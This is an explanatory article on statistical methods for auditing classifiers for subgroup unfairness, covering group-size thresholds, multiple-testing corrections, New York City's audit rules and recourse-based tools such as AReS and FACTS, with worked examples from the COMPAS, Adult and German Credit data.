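A tester can make small groups' rates less extreme instead of dropping the groups. Němeček and colleagues mention a measure called differential fairness that does this with a statistical prior, which works like adding a few imaginary records to every group. With one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal, a group of two people who were both refused has an approval rate of 25% instead of 0%. The same records barely affect a group of 200 refused people, whose rate becomes 0.5%. Němeček and colleagues warn that with many sensitive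 features, the setting of the prior determines the result. Most groups are then so small that the imaginary records outweigh the real ones.

### The people outside the group

TestSGD applies its size threshold only to the people inside the group. This is a problem because the comparison group can be very small. In its worst result on the Bank Marketing data, the rate for clients aged 10 to 89 was 38.2 points below the rate for clients aged 90 or over. Zhang and Wang describe this as discrimination against young clients, though they leave it to experts to decide whether it's real discrimination.

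The rule set "aged 90 or over" would surely fail a 5% threshold, because few of the roughly 45,000 clients can be that old. "Aged 10 to 89" easily passes, although it compares the same two groups and has the same score.

Zhang and Wang don't say how many clients are 90 or over, but TestSGD generates 1,000 inputs for that group. If the file contains ten such clients, each is the source of about 100 inputs. Zhang and Wang's formula treats these inputs as 1,000 different people, so it gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the gap. With ten people, the margin for the group's rate alone would be about 31 points.

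They also retrained the network to close this gap, which lowered the score from 38.2 to 5.4 and accuracy by a point. The rate for the oldest clients dropped from 41.5% to 12.3%, and the rate for everyone else rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. If these rates hold across the whole file, the retrained network predicts that about 1,600 more people will open a deposit, as a result of closing a gap with a few very old clients.

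A tester can avoid this by applying the threshold to both the group and the records outside it, so that a group must contain between 5% and 95% of the records.

### The whole rule set or each condition?

It's also unclear what TestSGD's threshold applies to. In Zhang and Wang's formal definition, it applies to the whole rule set, so at least 5% of people must meet all the conditions. But in describing their experiments, they say each condition must cover 5% of people and the whole rule set may cover fewer. Three unrelated conditions that each cover 5% of people together cover 0.0125%, which is less than one person in the 7,000 or so COMPAS records.

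The Law School results fit the formal definition. With a 5% threshold, black women are among the top three groups, but black men, who have a higher score, appear only when the threshold is 1%. If the threshold applied to each condition separately, "black" and "male" would both have passed at 5%, and black men would have ranked first.

The COMPAS results at 5% fit the other version better. The third-worst group in those results is Hispanic men aged 50 to 59. Only 14.5% of defendants in Zhou and colleagues' copy of the data are neither African-American nor white. Hispanic men in their fifties would have to make up more than a third of that remainder to reach 5% of all records, which is hard to believe.

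Neither version can explain why TestSGD reported no frequent rule sets for COMPAS at 20% and 50%. "Male" is a rule set by itself, and men are about 81% of the records. Counting only rule sets that use all three features wouldn't explain the zeros either. African-American and white men together are 69% of the records, so "male, African-American or white, aged 20 to 69" would easily pass at 20%. The zeros probably come from a mistake in the program or the table. Papers would be easier to check if they gave the number of people in every group they report.

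### Weighting a disparity by size

A threshold treats a group with 5.1% of the records as fully important and one with 4.9% as irrelevant. The score that Kearns and colleagues use, a group's gap multiplied by its share of the population, has no such cutoff. Their criterion, statistical parity subgroup fairness, requires for every group S that

P(S) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S)| ≤ γ

where P(S) is the group's share, Ŷ = 1 is a favourable prediction and γ is the largest score that the tester will tolerate. The score is the number of favourable predictions that the group is missing (or has in excess), divided by the number of people in the whole population.

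Zhou and colleagues' COMPAS figures show how much the weighting changes the ranking. The rows for women come from the subtraction above.

| Group | Share of records | Gap to overall rate (points) | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 42.5% | −19.4 | 8.3 |
| African-Americans | 51.4% | −18.2 | 9.4 |
| White women | 7.8% | +18.0 | 1.4 |
| White defendants | 34.1% | +14.8 | 5.1 |
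| African-American women | 8.9% | −12.5 | 1.1 |
| Men | 81.0% | −1.4 | 1.1 |

African-American women get the same weighted score as men in general, although their gap is nine times as large. The weighting may be reasonable for judging how many predictions are affected, but it's much less useful for finding out which people the model treats worst.

The tolerance γ also acts as a hidden size threshold. The largest possible shortfall in this example is 55.8 points, for a group that never gets a low-risk prediction. If γ is 1 point, the model could give no low-risk predictions to any group with less than 1.8% of the records and still pass.

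Weighting does solve the Bank Marketing problem, because a group and everyone outside it always get the same score. Whatever one side is missing, the other has in excess. The score equals

share inside × share outside × gap between the two sides

so if ten of the 45,000 clients are 90 or over, the gap of 38.2 points shrinks to less than 0.01.

Němeček and colleagues proved that this score is closely related to another measure, maximum subgroup discrepancy, which looks for the group whose share of the favourable predictions differs most from its share of the unfavourable ones. For any single group, the relationship is

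difference between the two shares = weighted score ÷ [P(Ŷ = 1) × P(Ŷ = 0)]

In the bank example, black women received 5 of the 800 approvals (0.6%) and 95 of the 800 refusals (11.9%), a difference of 11.25 points. Their weighted score is 2.8125 points, and dividing it by 0.5 × 0.5 gives the same 11.25. The divisor is the same for every group, so the same group is always worst by both measures.

The weighted score can still be much smaller than the difference in shares. If a model approves 99% of people, the divisor is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the difference in shares is about 100 times the weighted score. That difference can't exceed 100 points, so the weighted score can't exceed 0.99 points. With a tolerance of 1 point, this model would pass even if every person it refused were a black woman. A tester who uses the weighted score therefore has to consider the overall approval rate when setting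 γ.

### Size floors in law

Zhang and Wang suggest that lawmakers should probably decide what threshold is reasonable. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools include a size threshold for a related purpose. They require an independent auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic men. The rule text published by American Legal Publishing allows the auditor to leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. The city added this exception after comments from employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups, according to NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023).

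If an audit excludes a category, the published summary must justify the exclusion and still give the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate, according to National Law Review. Readers can then calculate the missing ratio by dividing that rate by the highest rate of any group. TestSGD and Fairpriori could similarly list the groups they skipped, along with their sizes.

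Leaving out tiny categories also keeps the other categories' ratios stable. Suppose an employer selects all three applicants in one category and half the applicants in the category with the next-highest selection rate. Including the three-person category lowers the second category's ratio from 1 to 0.5, well below the four-fifths guideline.

But a 2% threshold has the same weakness here as in data mining. It is 10 people in an audit of 500 applicants and 20,000 in an audit of a million, and with 20,000 people the auditor could measure the group's rate to within a percentage point. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes other options the rules offer employers with too few records. An employer can give the auditor its own records even if they aren't statistically significant alone. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically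 significant audit, the auditor can use test data, and the summary must explain why and where the data came from.

Mufson and colleagues describe the city's 2% exception as consistent with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines may soon disappear. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that their approach to disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group without singling it out, conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the government's personnel office then removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations, effective July 31, with limited practical effect on private employers.

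The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII against private employers, also plans to rescind the Guidelines, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The law firm Seyfarth says this plan covers the interpretive parts and their appendix. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review, and these are evidently the guidelines it means. Withdrawing them wouldn't by itself change New York's exception, because the city's own rule contains the 2% figure.

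## How can a real disparity be told from chance?

TestSGD estimates each of the two rates in its score from about 1,000 generated inputs. Either rate can be off by chance, so TestSGD gives every score a margin of error.

### TestSGD's margin of error

Zhang and colleagues calculate the usual 95% margin of error for each rate p, 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where n is the number of generated inputs, and add the two margins. In the census example, the rates of 28.3% and 9.1% have margins of 2.8 and 1.8 points, so the score of 19.2 has a total margin of 4.6 points. Whenever the total is above 5 points, TestSGD generates more inputs, up to about 1,540 on each side.

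Adding the margins is cautious because it allows for both rates being off by their full margins in opposite directions, which seldom happens when the errors are independent. The standard method takes the square root of the sum of the squared margins, which gives √(2.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 3.3 points. Zhang and colleagues put their confidence in the summed margin at 90.25%, the chance that both rates are within their own margins (0.95 × 0.95). That figure is a minimum, and with 1,000 independent inputs on each side, the true confidence is about 99%.

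However, TestSGD ignores the margin of error when reporting groups. If a tester tolerates gaps of up to 18 points, it would still report this group because the measured gap is 19.2, even though the true gap could easily be 17.

So the margin is wider than necessary for a single group that the tester picked in advance. But it omits two other sources of error, both of which can be much larger.

### Generated inputs are not new people

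The formula treats altered copies of the same few people as independent draws from the population, as with the bank clients aged 90 or over. This also affects groups that pass the 5% threshold. Zhang and colleagues' copy of the German Credit data has 600 records, so a group that just reaches the threshold has 30 people. For their top group, with rates of 72.5% inside and 50.6% outside, TestSGD would generate about 1,380 inputs on each side and give a margin of 5 points. If the group has 30 people and the network nearly always treats the copies like the originals, the group provides effectively only 30 independent results. The margin is then about 16.5 points, even by the less cautious method, compared with a gap of 21.9 points between the two rates.

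That network also has an accuracy of 100%. Nobody can predict loan repayments that well, so it has almost certainly memorised its training data. TestSGD alters records from that same data, so the score may mostly reflect who happened to repay in this dataset rather than how the network would treat new applicants.

Fairpriori does not generate inputs, which Zhou and colleagues say "eliminates the possibility of error in the metric calculation". But the 6,171 defendants in their COMPAS data are only a sample of the people a court might use the model on.

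Chance hardly matters for large groups. The data include about 2,600 African-American men, so the margin of error for their rate is under 2 points, and their rate differs from the overall rate by 19.4 points. But a group with 1% of the records has 62 people, so a rate of 50% would have a margin of 12 points.

### Why the largest gap is usually too large

The second source of error is searching through many groups. Suppose a model approves every applicant with a probability of 50%, whatever their features, and a tester measures 200 separate groups of 100 people. The 95% margin of error for each group is about 10 points, so about ten groups will fall outside it by chance. In half of all such audits, the largest gap is above 14.6 points. A tester who reports only the largest gap would write "14.6 points, plus or minus 10", which looks like solid evidence of discrimination even though the model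 treats all applicants the same.

Ranking groups by estimated disparity favours those whose estimates came out too high. Even if the top group's disparity is real, the group probably ranked first partly by luck, and its true gap is probably smaller than estimated.

TestSGD's cautious margin helps a little. If the model is fair and the two sides have equal margins, about 0.6% of rule sets will still exceed the total margin by chance, or about nine of the 1,590 in the COMPAS search. Random variation in the generated inputs can't explain a gap of 62 points, but it matters for the smaller gaps in the text networks.

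The largest gap among 876 rule sets for the film reviews was 6.6 points. If the network is fair, any one rule set has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of showing a gap that large in a single run, so 876 rule sets would produce 0.2 such gaps on average, which is too many to rule out chance. The 6.5-point gap for the Wikipedia comments is much less likely to be due to chance (the expected number is at most 0.001), because rates near 10% vary less than rates near 50%. Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs, which strengthens both results, although every run starts from the same records.

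### Testing on new data or testing more strictly

The simplest remedy is to search one half of the records and then test only the top few groups on the other half. In the example of the fair model, new people from the "worst" group would have an approval rate of about 50%, and the finding would disappear. Neither half should contain records that the developers used for training, or the tester may again be measuring what the model memorised. However, halving the data makes every margin of error about 41% wider.

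A tester can also keep the data together and demand stronger evidence for each group. The evidence is usually a p-value, the probability that a fair model would show a gap at least this large by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% cutoff by the number of tests, giving about 0.003% for 1,590 rule sets. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real disparities.

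The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to m groups as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the first with 5% ÷ m, the second with 2 × 5% ÷ m, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is no higher than its cutoff. Flag that group and all the groups before it.

Here is an invented example with five groups:

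| Group | p-value | Cutoff | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1% | Yes |
| B | 2.4% | 2% | Yes |
| C | 2.7% | 3% | Yes |
| D | 3.9% | 4% | Yes |
| E | 30% | 5% | No |

Group B misses its cutoff, but the procedure still flags it because D, further down, meets its cutoff. The Bonferroni correction would flag only A. The procedure flags more groups, but the tester accepts that on average up to 5% of the flagged groups will be false alarms.

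This guarantee is less certain for rule mining because mined groups overlap heavily. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) prove it for their own test only when the groups don't overlap. A stricter version works for any overlap. It divides the 5% by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of rule sets. For 1,590 rule sets, the sum is about 8.

Tang and colleagues also object to testing whether a gap is exactly zero, because with enough records such a test will flag even a trivial gap of half a point. In their approach, the auditor chooses a tolerance and a direction beforehand, then uses held-out data to test whether the gap exceeds the tolerance in that direction. The auditor calculates a lower limit for the true gap and reports a violation only if this limit is above the tolerance. In the census example, a standard approximation puts the limit at 16.4 points,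 if the inputs were independent. That would be a violation with a tolerance of 10 points, but not with one of 18.

Their own calculation uses empirical likelihood, which gives the records unequal weights so that the weighted data show a particular gap, then measures how far from equal the weights have to be. A gap that requires very unequal weights is implausible. For early warnings, where missing a disparity is worse than a false alarm, they offer a more sensitive test that raises more false alarms when the true gap is right at the tolerance.

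### Different tests for large and small groups

All these corrections need a reliable p-value or interval for each group, but the usual formulas are unreliable for small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) therefore switches methods according to the amount of data.

They sort the records into four cells, for favourable and unfavourable predictions inside and outside the group. If every cell has at least 30 records, they use a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error and flags the group if the result is beyond ±1.96. If any cell has fewer, they use a Bayesian test:

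1. Add one imaginary record to each cell.
2. Draw many random sets of the four cells' true shares, with shares close to the observed ones coming up more often.
3. Calculate the gap for each draw.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of these gaps, and flag the group if zero is outside it.

The table shows why the switch is necessary. It gives both intervals, in percentage points, for four groups in the Adult census data, where the model predicts who has a high income.

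| Group | People | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The model evidently predicted a low income for both girls. With a rate of 0%, the term p × (1 − p) is zero, so the formula treats the group's rate as known exactly and gives an interval about one point wide for a group of two people. TestSGD's margin has the same flaw. Bootstrapping, which resamples the records at random many times, gives the same narrow interval because every resample of the girls' predictions contains only low-income ones. The Bayesian interval is so wide that one can conclude almost nothing about the group from it, which is appropriate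 for two people.

Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. If a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the test can show that the model disadvantages it. At that size, a fair model would refuse every member with a probability of 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls group sizes below this limit the "no-power zone".

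When the overall refusal rate is 50%, a group of ten needs nine refusals for the test to flag it, and when the rate is 30%, six are enough. Six looks a little low, because a model that refuses 30% of people at random would refuse six or more in 4.7% of groups of ten, nearly twice the test's target of 2.5% on each side.

Ferrara and colleagues trained models on the COMPAS and Adult data, using 20 random splits into training and test records, and compared their test with a fixed threshold of 10 points. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed threshold flagged unfairness in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same result in every split. In the Adult data, their test flagged a large group whose gap was below 10 points. That gap is probably real, but unlike Tang and colleagues' tolerance, their test doesn't address whether the gap is large enough to matter.

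The exact point where the method switches makes little difference. On the Adult data, the test raised 1,097 flags across all groups and splits with the switch at 30 records per cell, 1,098 at 10 and 1,159 at 1.

The published procedure tests each group separately and doesn't correct for the number of groups. The Adult data have 89 possible groups, so 20 splits produce up to 1,780 tests, and a completely fair model would fail about 89 of them by chance. Chance can therefore account for only a small part of the 1,097 flags, but the procedure doesn't identify which flags are due to chance.

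### One bound for every group

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, limit the error for all groups at once. Their measure is the maximum subgroup discrepancy (MSD) from the previous section:

MSD = the largest value of |P(S | favourable) − P(S | unfavourable)| over all groups S

In the bank example, it is 11.25 points, the figure for black women.

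Němeček and colleagues use mixed-integer optimisation, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, to find the worst group. Each possible condition has a variable that is 1 if the condition is in the rule set and 0 if not, and each record has a variable that is 1 if the record is in the group. Constraints ensure that a record is in the group exactly when it meets every chosen condition, and that the group contains at least ten records. The solver searches for the conditions that make the difference in shares as large as possible.

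The solver avoids trying every combination by calculating a ceiling on the difference in shares for a whole family of rule sets at once. It discards any family whose ceiling is below the best result so far. A simple ceiling, for example, comes from the group's own shares. If a group has 4% of the approvals and 3% of the refusals, no smaller group inside it can have a difference above 4 points. Once the solver has found a difference of 5 points elsewhere, it can skip every rule set that adds conditions to the one defining that group. Pruning by disparity is safe here because the ceiling already allows for any difference the extra conditions might reveal.

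The bound on the error applies to d yes-or-no features and at least N records with each outcome. With a probability of at least 1 − 2δ,

true MSD ≤ measured MSD + 4 × √((2d + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2N)

With five features, 10,000 records for each outcome and δ = 0.05, the last term is 4 × √(13.7 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.105. So if the measured MSD is 3 points, the tester can be 90% confident that no group's true difference is above 13.5 points. The proof limits the error for every group in both directions, so a measured difference of 15 points would mean, with the same confidence, a true difference of at least 4.5. No further correction for multiple tests is necessary.

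The bound stays manageable because it depends on the logarithm of the number of groups. Each feature can be "yes", "no" or absent from the rule set, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possibilities with five features, and the logarithm of 243 is only 5.5. For 5.8 billion groups, it is 22.5. (A feature with several values, such as race, counts as several yes-or-no features.)

The published formula is looser than necessary. It rounds the logarithm up to 2d, which is 10 in the example, and includes a factor of 2 that the standard inequality for yes-or-no data doesn't require. Without the rounding and the extra factor, the example's 10.5 points become 4.3.

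A bigger weakness is that the bound treats every group as if it were as hard to measure as one with half the population. In the bank example, with two features and 800 records for each outcome, the published formula gives an error of up to 27.7 points, and the tighter version gives 12.1. Both errors exceed the 11.25-point difference for black women, so neither version can confirm it. A tester who had picked black women in advance would have a margin of error of only 2.3 points. The bound is more useful for ruling out a huge difference in any group than for confirming a disparity in a small one.

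Němeček and colleagues tested the measure on ten datasets from the 2018 US census survey. In five, they compared Californians with different outcomes, such as incomes above and below $50,000, and in the other five they compared the populations of two states. None of the datasets includes a trained model's predictions, so the experiments test the measure but provide no evidence about unfair models. They drew samples ranging from 1,000 records to the full data, five times at each size, to see how quickly each measure's value stabilized as the sample grew.

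The MSD came close to its final value with relatively few records. Total variation, which adds up the differences over all fully specified groups, kept changing as the samples grew, in some cases by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Maximum mean discrepancy settled about as fast as the MSD, but it doesn't identify a group. It was also about the same for Hawaii and Maine as for Mississippi and New Hampshire, although the MSD was roughly 0.7 for one pair and 0.3 for the other. The solver found the worst group within ten minutes in all but 13 of about 250 runs, even though the state comparisons have 5.8 billion possible groups.

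### Counting only the part that chance can't explain

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses a measure called significant excess, which reflects both the size of a disparity and how certain it is, as a flag or a raw gap alone does not. Significant excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the group's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero.

With the Bayesian intervals in the table above, the excess is 9.7 points for black people and 11.5 for white women over 65. It is zero for the two smallest groups, including the group of two girls, which has the largest raw gap of the four at nearly 20 points. Averaging the excess over all groups gives a single score for the model.

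The intervals come from Ferrara and colleagues' test and aren't corrected for the number of groups, so a fair model can still score slightly above zero. The paper describes the test as already correcting for multiple groups, but the published procedure doesn't. The paper does correct for them when counting violations, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The table shows the average counts for ordinary neural networks, tested on whether people with a favourable true outcome were equally likely to get a favourable prediction.

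| Data | Test records | Groups tested | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 40,700 | 221 | 61 |
| COMPAS | 2,483 | 35 | 27 |
| German Credit | 500 | 31 | 0.3 |

The paper also applies the idea during training, with a method called SAFER that mainly penalises a network for the part of each gap that is unlikely to be due to noise. Among the settings that at least halved the average excess, SAFER had the lowest prediction error on all five datasets. On the Adult dataset, its log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, was 0.383, compared with 0.411 for the best rival.

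On the German Credit data, the network's log loss stayed at about 0.53 with the allowance for noise, even under a strong fairness penalty. Without the allowance, the penalty pushed the network to close gaps that were mostly indistinguishable from chance, and the loss rose to about 0.69, which is what a model would score by giving every borrower a 50% chance of being a good credit risk.

The network could still be unfair even though German Credit shows almost no violations. If a group in the test data has 50 borrowers, 35 of whom repaid, and the network predicts good credit for 85% of those 35, the margin is about 12 points, so a real gap of 10 points would probably go unnoticed. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can remain uncertified, and that SAFER then does little to reduce it. People in the smallest minorities are therefore the least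 likely to benefit.

The more groups a tester searches, the more people each group must contain for the tester to detect a real gap reliably. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 points. The tester needs about 200 people in a group chosen in advance, but about 600 if the group is one of 1,590 and the tester uses the Bonferroni correction. Generating more inputs from the same records can't substitute for the extra people. The tester has to find more people in the group, or have a reason to examine that group before the search begins.

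## Can rules show that some groups must change more to get a better decision?

A refusal shows that an applicant fell below a model's cutoff, but not by how much. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone with at least 60 points, and refuses 40% of men and 40% of women. All the refused men have 55 points and all the refused women have 50. Paying off an overdraft adds 5 points, and so does finding a guarantor. A refused man needs to do only one of these to be approved, while a refused woman needs to do both. Because the refusal rates are equal, the group fairness score is zero and TestSGD would detect no discrimination.

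Researchers use the term "recourse" for the changes that would turn a refusal into an approval. Several of their tools use rules to compare recourse between groups.

Equal recourse can also hide unequal refusals. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, describe two groups of the same size whose refused members face the same average cost, although the model refuses 1,000 people in one group and 100 in the other. They therefore multiply two numbers:

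cost per member of the group = average cost for refused members × refusal rate

By this measure, the first group must change ten times as much. A stricter version counts only people who deserved approval, such as applicants who would have repaid, because they shouldn't have to change anything.

The burden of making a change is hard to measure. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that following advice to retake a test is easier for students who can afford tutoring.

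### AReS

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, present AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), which describes a model's recourse in a short list of rules. It works in four steps:

1. Apriori proposes combinations of conditions that at least 1% of the records satisfy.
2. AReS assembles these into rules with three parts. An outer "if" names a group, an inner "if" describes a situation within it, and a "then" gives the change. The inner "if" and the "then" must mention the same features, with at least one difference.
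3. It makes the change in the records of refused people who fit the rule and runs the model on them again.
4. An optimiser picks a small collection of rules. It balances how often the advice works, how many refused people it covers, how hard the features are to change and how large the changes are. The list can have at most 20 rules and ten groups, with at most seven conditions in the "if" parts of a rule.

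The user can restrict the outer "if" to chosen features, such as race. These rules come from a neural network trained on the German Credit data:

| Group | Situation | Change | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who are not foreign workers | Missed payments, critical loans | No critical loans | 1 |
| Men who are not foreign workers | Unemployed, critical loans, no guarantor | No critical loans, a guarantor | 2 |
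| Men who are foreign workers | Unskilled, at most 1 year in job | Skilled, at least 4 years in job | 2 |
| Men who are foreign workers | Unemployed, no guarantor, no co-applicant | Employed, a guarantor, a co-applicant | 3 |
| Women | Unmarried, no house | Married, owns a house | 2 |

Foreign men seem to have to change more than other men. But the rules describe people in different situations, so the table doesn't show that the network treats a foreign man differently from another man with an otherwise identical record. The row for women is doubtful because this file's codes for sex are faulty. That row also shows that AReS can recommend marriage as a way to get a loan.

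To discourage such advice, AReS needs to know how hard each feature is to change. Rawal and Lakkaraju suggest asking experts to compare features in pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the answers into costs:

share who say that feature i is harder to change than j = e^(cost of i) ÷ (e^(cost of i) + e^(cost of j))

If 80% of experts say that raising one's income is harder than opening a bank account, the cost assigned to income is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju drew these shares at random instead of asking experts. Their costs are useful for comparing tools that use the same numbers, but don't measure anyone's real effort.

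### How often the advice works

Recourse accuracy is the share of refused people whom the model would approve if they followed the advice. Rawal and Lakkaraju measured it on the German Credit data, the COMPAS records and bail records for 18,876 defendants. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the average cost.

| Model | COMPAS | German Credit | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 3 layers | 99.37%, 2.83 | 78.23%, 2.23 | 96.81%, 2.45 |
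| Neural network, 5 layers | 98.72%, 1.92 | 83.02%, 1.03 | 96.18%, 1.88 |
| Random forest | 72.43%, 2.52 | 39.87%, 1.09 | 97.11%, 1.78 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 76.17%, 3.88 | 58.32%, 1.67 | 97.84%, 1.18 |
| Logistic regression | 99.53%, 4.02 | 99.61%, 1.28 | 100%, 6.45 |
| Support vector machine | 99.64%, 0.88 | 100%, 2.45 | 100%, 4.35 |

The weakest result is for the random forest on German Credit, where the advice fails for six people in ten. Three rival methods that generate advice separately for each person did worse, with accuracies between 16% and 31%. All the accuracies may be somewhat too high, because Rawal and Lakkaraju tested the rules on the same records they used to build them.

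The random forest's low cost of 1.09 is misleading because the average includes only people for whom the advice worked. If AReS found working advice for 60% of refused white applicants and 20% of refused black applicants, the two groups' average costs could still be equal. An auditor therefore needs each group's accuracy as well as its cost.

The optimiser has only a weak mathematical guarantee. With three limits on the size of the list, its result is guaranteed to reach at least about 19% of the best possible score. The theorem that builds on this shows only that the advice fails for at most 81% of refused people.

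Rawal and Lakkaraju built a bail model to require two changes from non-white defendants and one from white defendants, and AReS recovered it exactly. In a small user study, most participants who saw AReS's summary of the model noticed the bias. This was an easy test for AReS, since the model was itself a list of rules in AReS's format.

Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that errors in a summary can hide real bias, especially against groups with few records, or suggest bias that doesn't exist. They recommend running AReS several times with different settings, showing each rule's accuracy, and treating a disparity as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of bias.

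*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) explains how rule summaries can mislead. Suppose refused applicants in two groups all need $2,000 more income. If the summary tells one group to earn $2,000 more and the other to earn $5,000 more, the reader sees a bias that isn't there. A rule that covers only the people closest to the cutoff can also make a whole group seem to need less change than it does. A reliable comparison therefore needs the smallest change that works for each person, for as many refused people as possible. The GLOBE-CE method fixes only the direction of the change, such as "more income and less debt", and lets the amount vary from person to person. In the benchmark *CEL* (2026), this worked for nearly everyone, while AReS, which prescribes a fixed change, had only moderate success.

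### The 2022 re-examination

Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni rebuilt AReS in *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), a year before their GLOBE-CE paper. They found AReS slow and poorly suited to continuous features. Each rule has three parts, so 1,000 candidate combinations give up to a billion possible rules. Dividing a continuous feature into only a few bands makes the recommended changes unrealistic, but Apriori takes too long when there are many.

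They changed each stage of the search:

- **Building rules:** They dropped candidates that could never form an "if-then" pair. In another version, they ran Apriori again for each "if" to find suitable changes.
- **Testing rules:** They tested only some of the rules. One run on German Credit produced 119,708 rules, which together worked for 84% of refused applicants. Testing them all took 300 seconds, but the accuracy had already reached 84% after five.
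- **Choosing rules:** They passed only the most accurate ones to the optimiser.

Within five minutes, the new version reached accuracies that had taken their copy of AReS 45 minutes on German Credit and over 18 hours on a file of home-equity loan applications with only continuous features. (The copy was not identical to the original. Among other changes, it left out some of the optimiser's repeated passes.)

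The faster version is less useful for comparing groups than these times suggest. In these runs, Ley and colleagues gave no weight to how much change the advice required, because AReS was struggling to find enough advice that worked at all. They argue in a later paper that advice requiring more change than necessary can create or hide a disparity. Their support thresholds were also at least 24.5% in every complete run, compared with Rawal and Lakkaraju's 1%, so the automatic search couldn't pick out any group smaller than 24.5%.

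### FACTS: comparing people in similar situations

*Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) addresses the main weakness of the AReS table, which is that its groups are in different situations. Its tool, FACTS, first sets the sensitive feature aside. If that feature is sex, FP-growth looks for rule sets on the other features that describe at least 1% of refused men and at least 1% of refused women. It also looks for common combinations of feature values among approved people, which become the candidate changes. FACTS then applies each suitable change to everyone in the group and counts how many men and how many women the model would approve.

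In one test, on the Adult census data, "refused" means the model predicted a low income. One rule set covered married people with full-time clerical jobs. If they worked overtime and became executives or managers, the prediction would change for 72% of the men. None of the changes FACTS tried would reach its target of changing the prediction for 70% of the women. It therefore reports a bias against women with an infinite score, because no amount of change it tried was enough.

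This comparison is fairer than the one in the AReS table because the men and women share a marital status, working hours and type of job. FACTS also tests the same changes for both and treats each change as equally difficult for both, though the men and women may still differ in education or age. The infinite score is less meaningful than it seems, because it would still be infinite if the best change for women worked for 69% of them.

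### Definitions that disagree

Kavouras and colleagues don't settle on one definition of fair recourse. They rank groups separately by several, because the choice can determine who appears disadvantaged. In their illustration, a company's model has denied promotion to five employees of each race. These invented costs match their figures:

| Employees | Cost of recourse for each | Average cost | Share who can get recourse for 2 or less |
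|---|---|---|---|
| Race 0 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2.0 | 60% |
| Race 1 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 6 | 2.2 | 80% |

Race 1 is worse off by average cost, but only because of one employee. If nobody can realistically make changes with a cost above 2, race 0 is worse off.

The next table shows three groups from the Adult data, each ranked first (most unfair) by at least one definition. The ranks are in brackets.

| What FACTS compares | Never-married white people in their forties, not in a family | White, married, full-time clerical workers in private firms | Sales workers in their forties |
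|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people for whom some change works | Men worse off (2,950) | Women worse off (10,063) | Women worse off (275) |
| Number of changes that work for 70% | Men worse off (6) | Women worse off (1) | Equal |
| Cheapest change that works for 70% | Men worse off (1) | Women worse off (12) | Equal |
| Cheapest change that works for 30% | Equal | Equal | Women worse off (1) |

Among clerical workers, the shares of men and women who can get recourse differ by only 0.04 percentage points. But men have six more changes than women that reach the 70% target, most of which work for exactly 70% of the men. Sales workers count as equal at 70% because no change works for that many people of either sex.

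The choice of definition can also reverse the direction of the disparity within a single group. One group in a file of Chicago risk scores that Kavouras and colleagues also used consists of people with gang ties and two drug arrests. In this group, the share of people helped by the smallest changes is 13.8 points lower among white people than among Black people. When much larger changes are allowed, the share is 15.1 points lower among Black people. The average size of the change needed again makes white people look worse off, but it leaves out everyone for whom no change works, so a group with many such people can appear to need only small changes.

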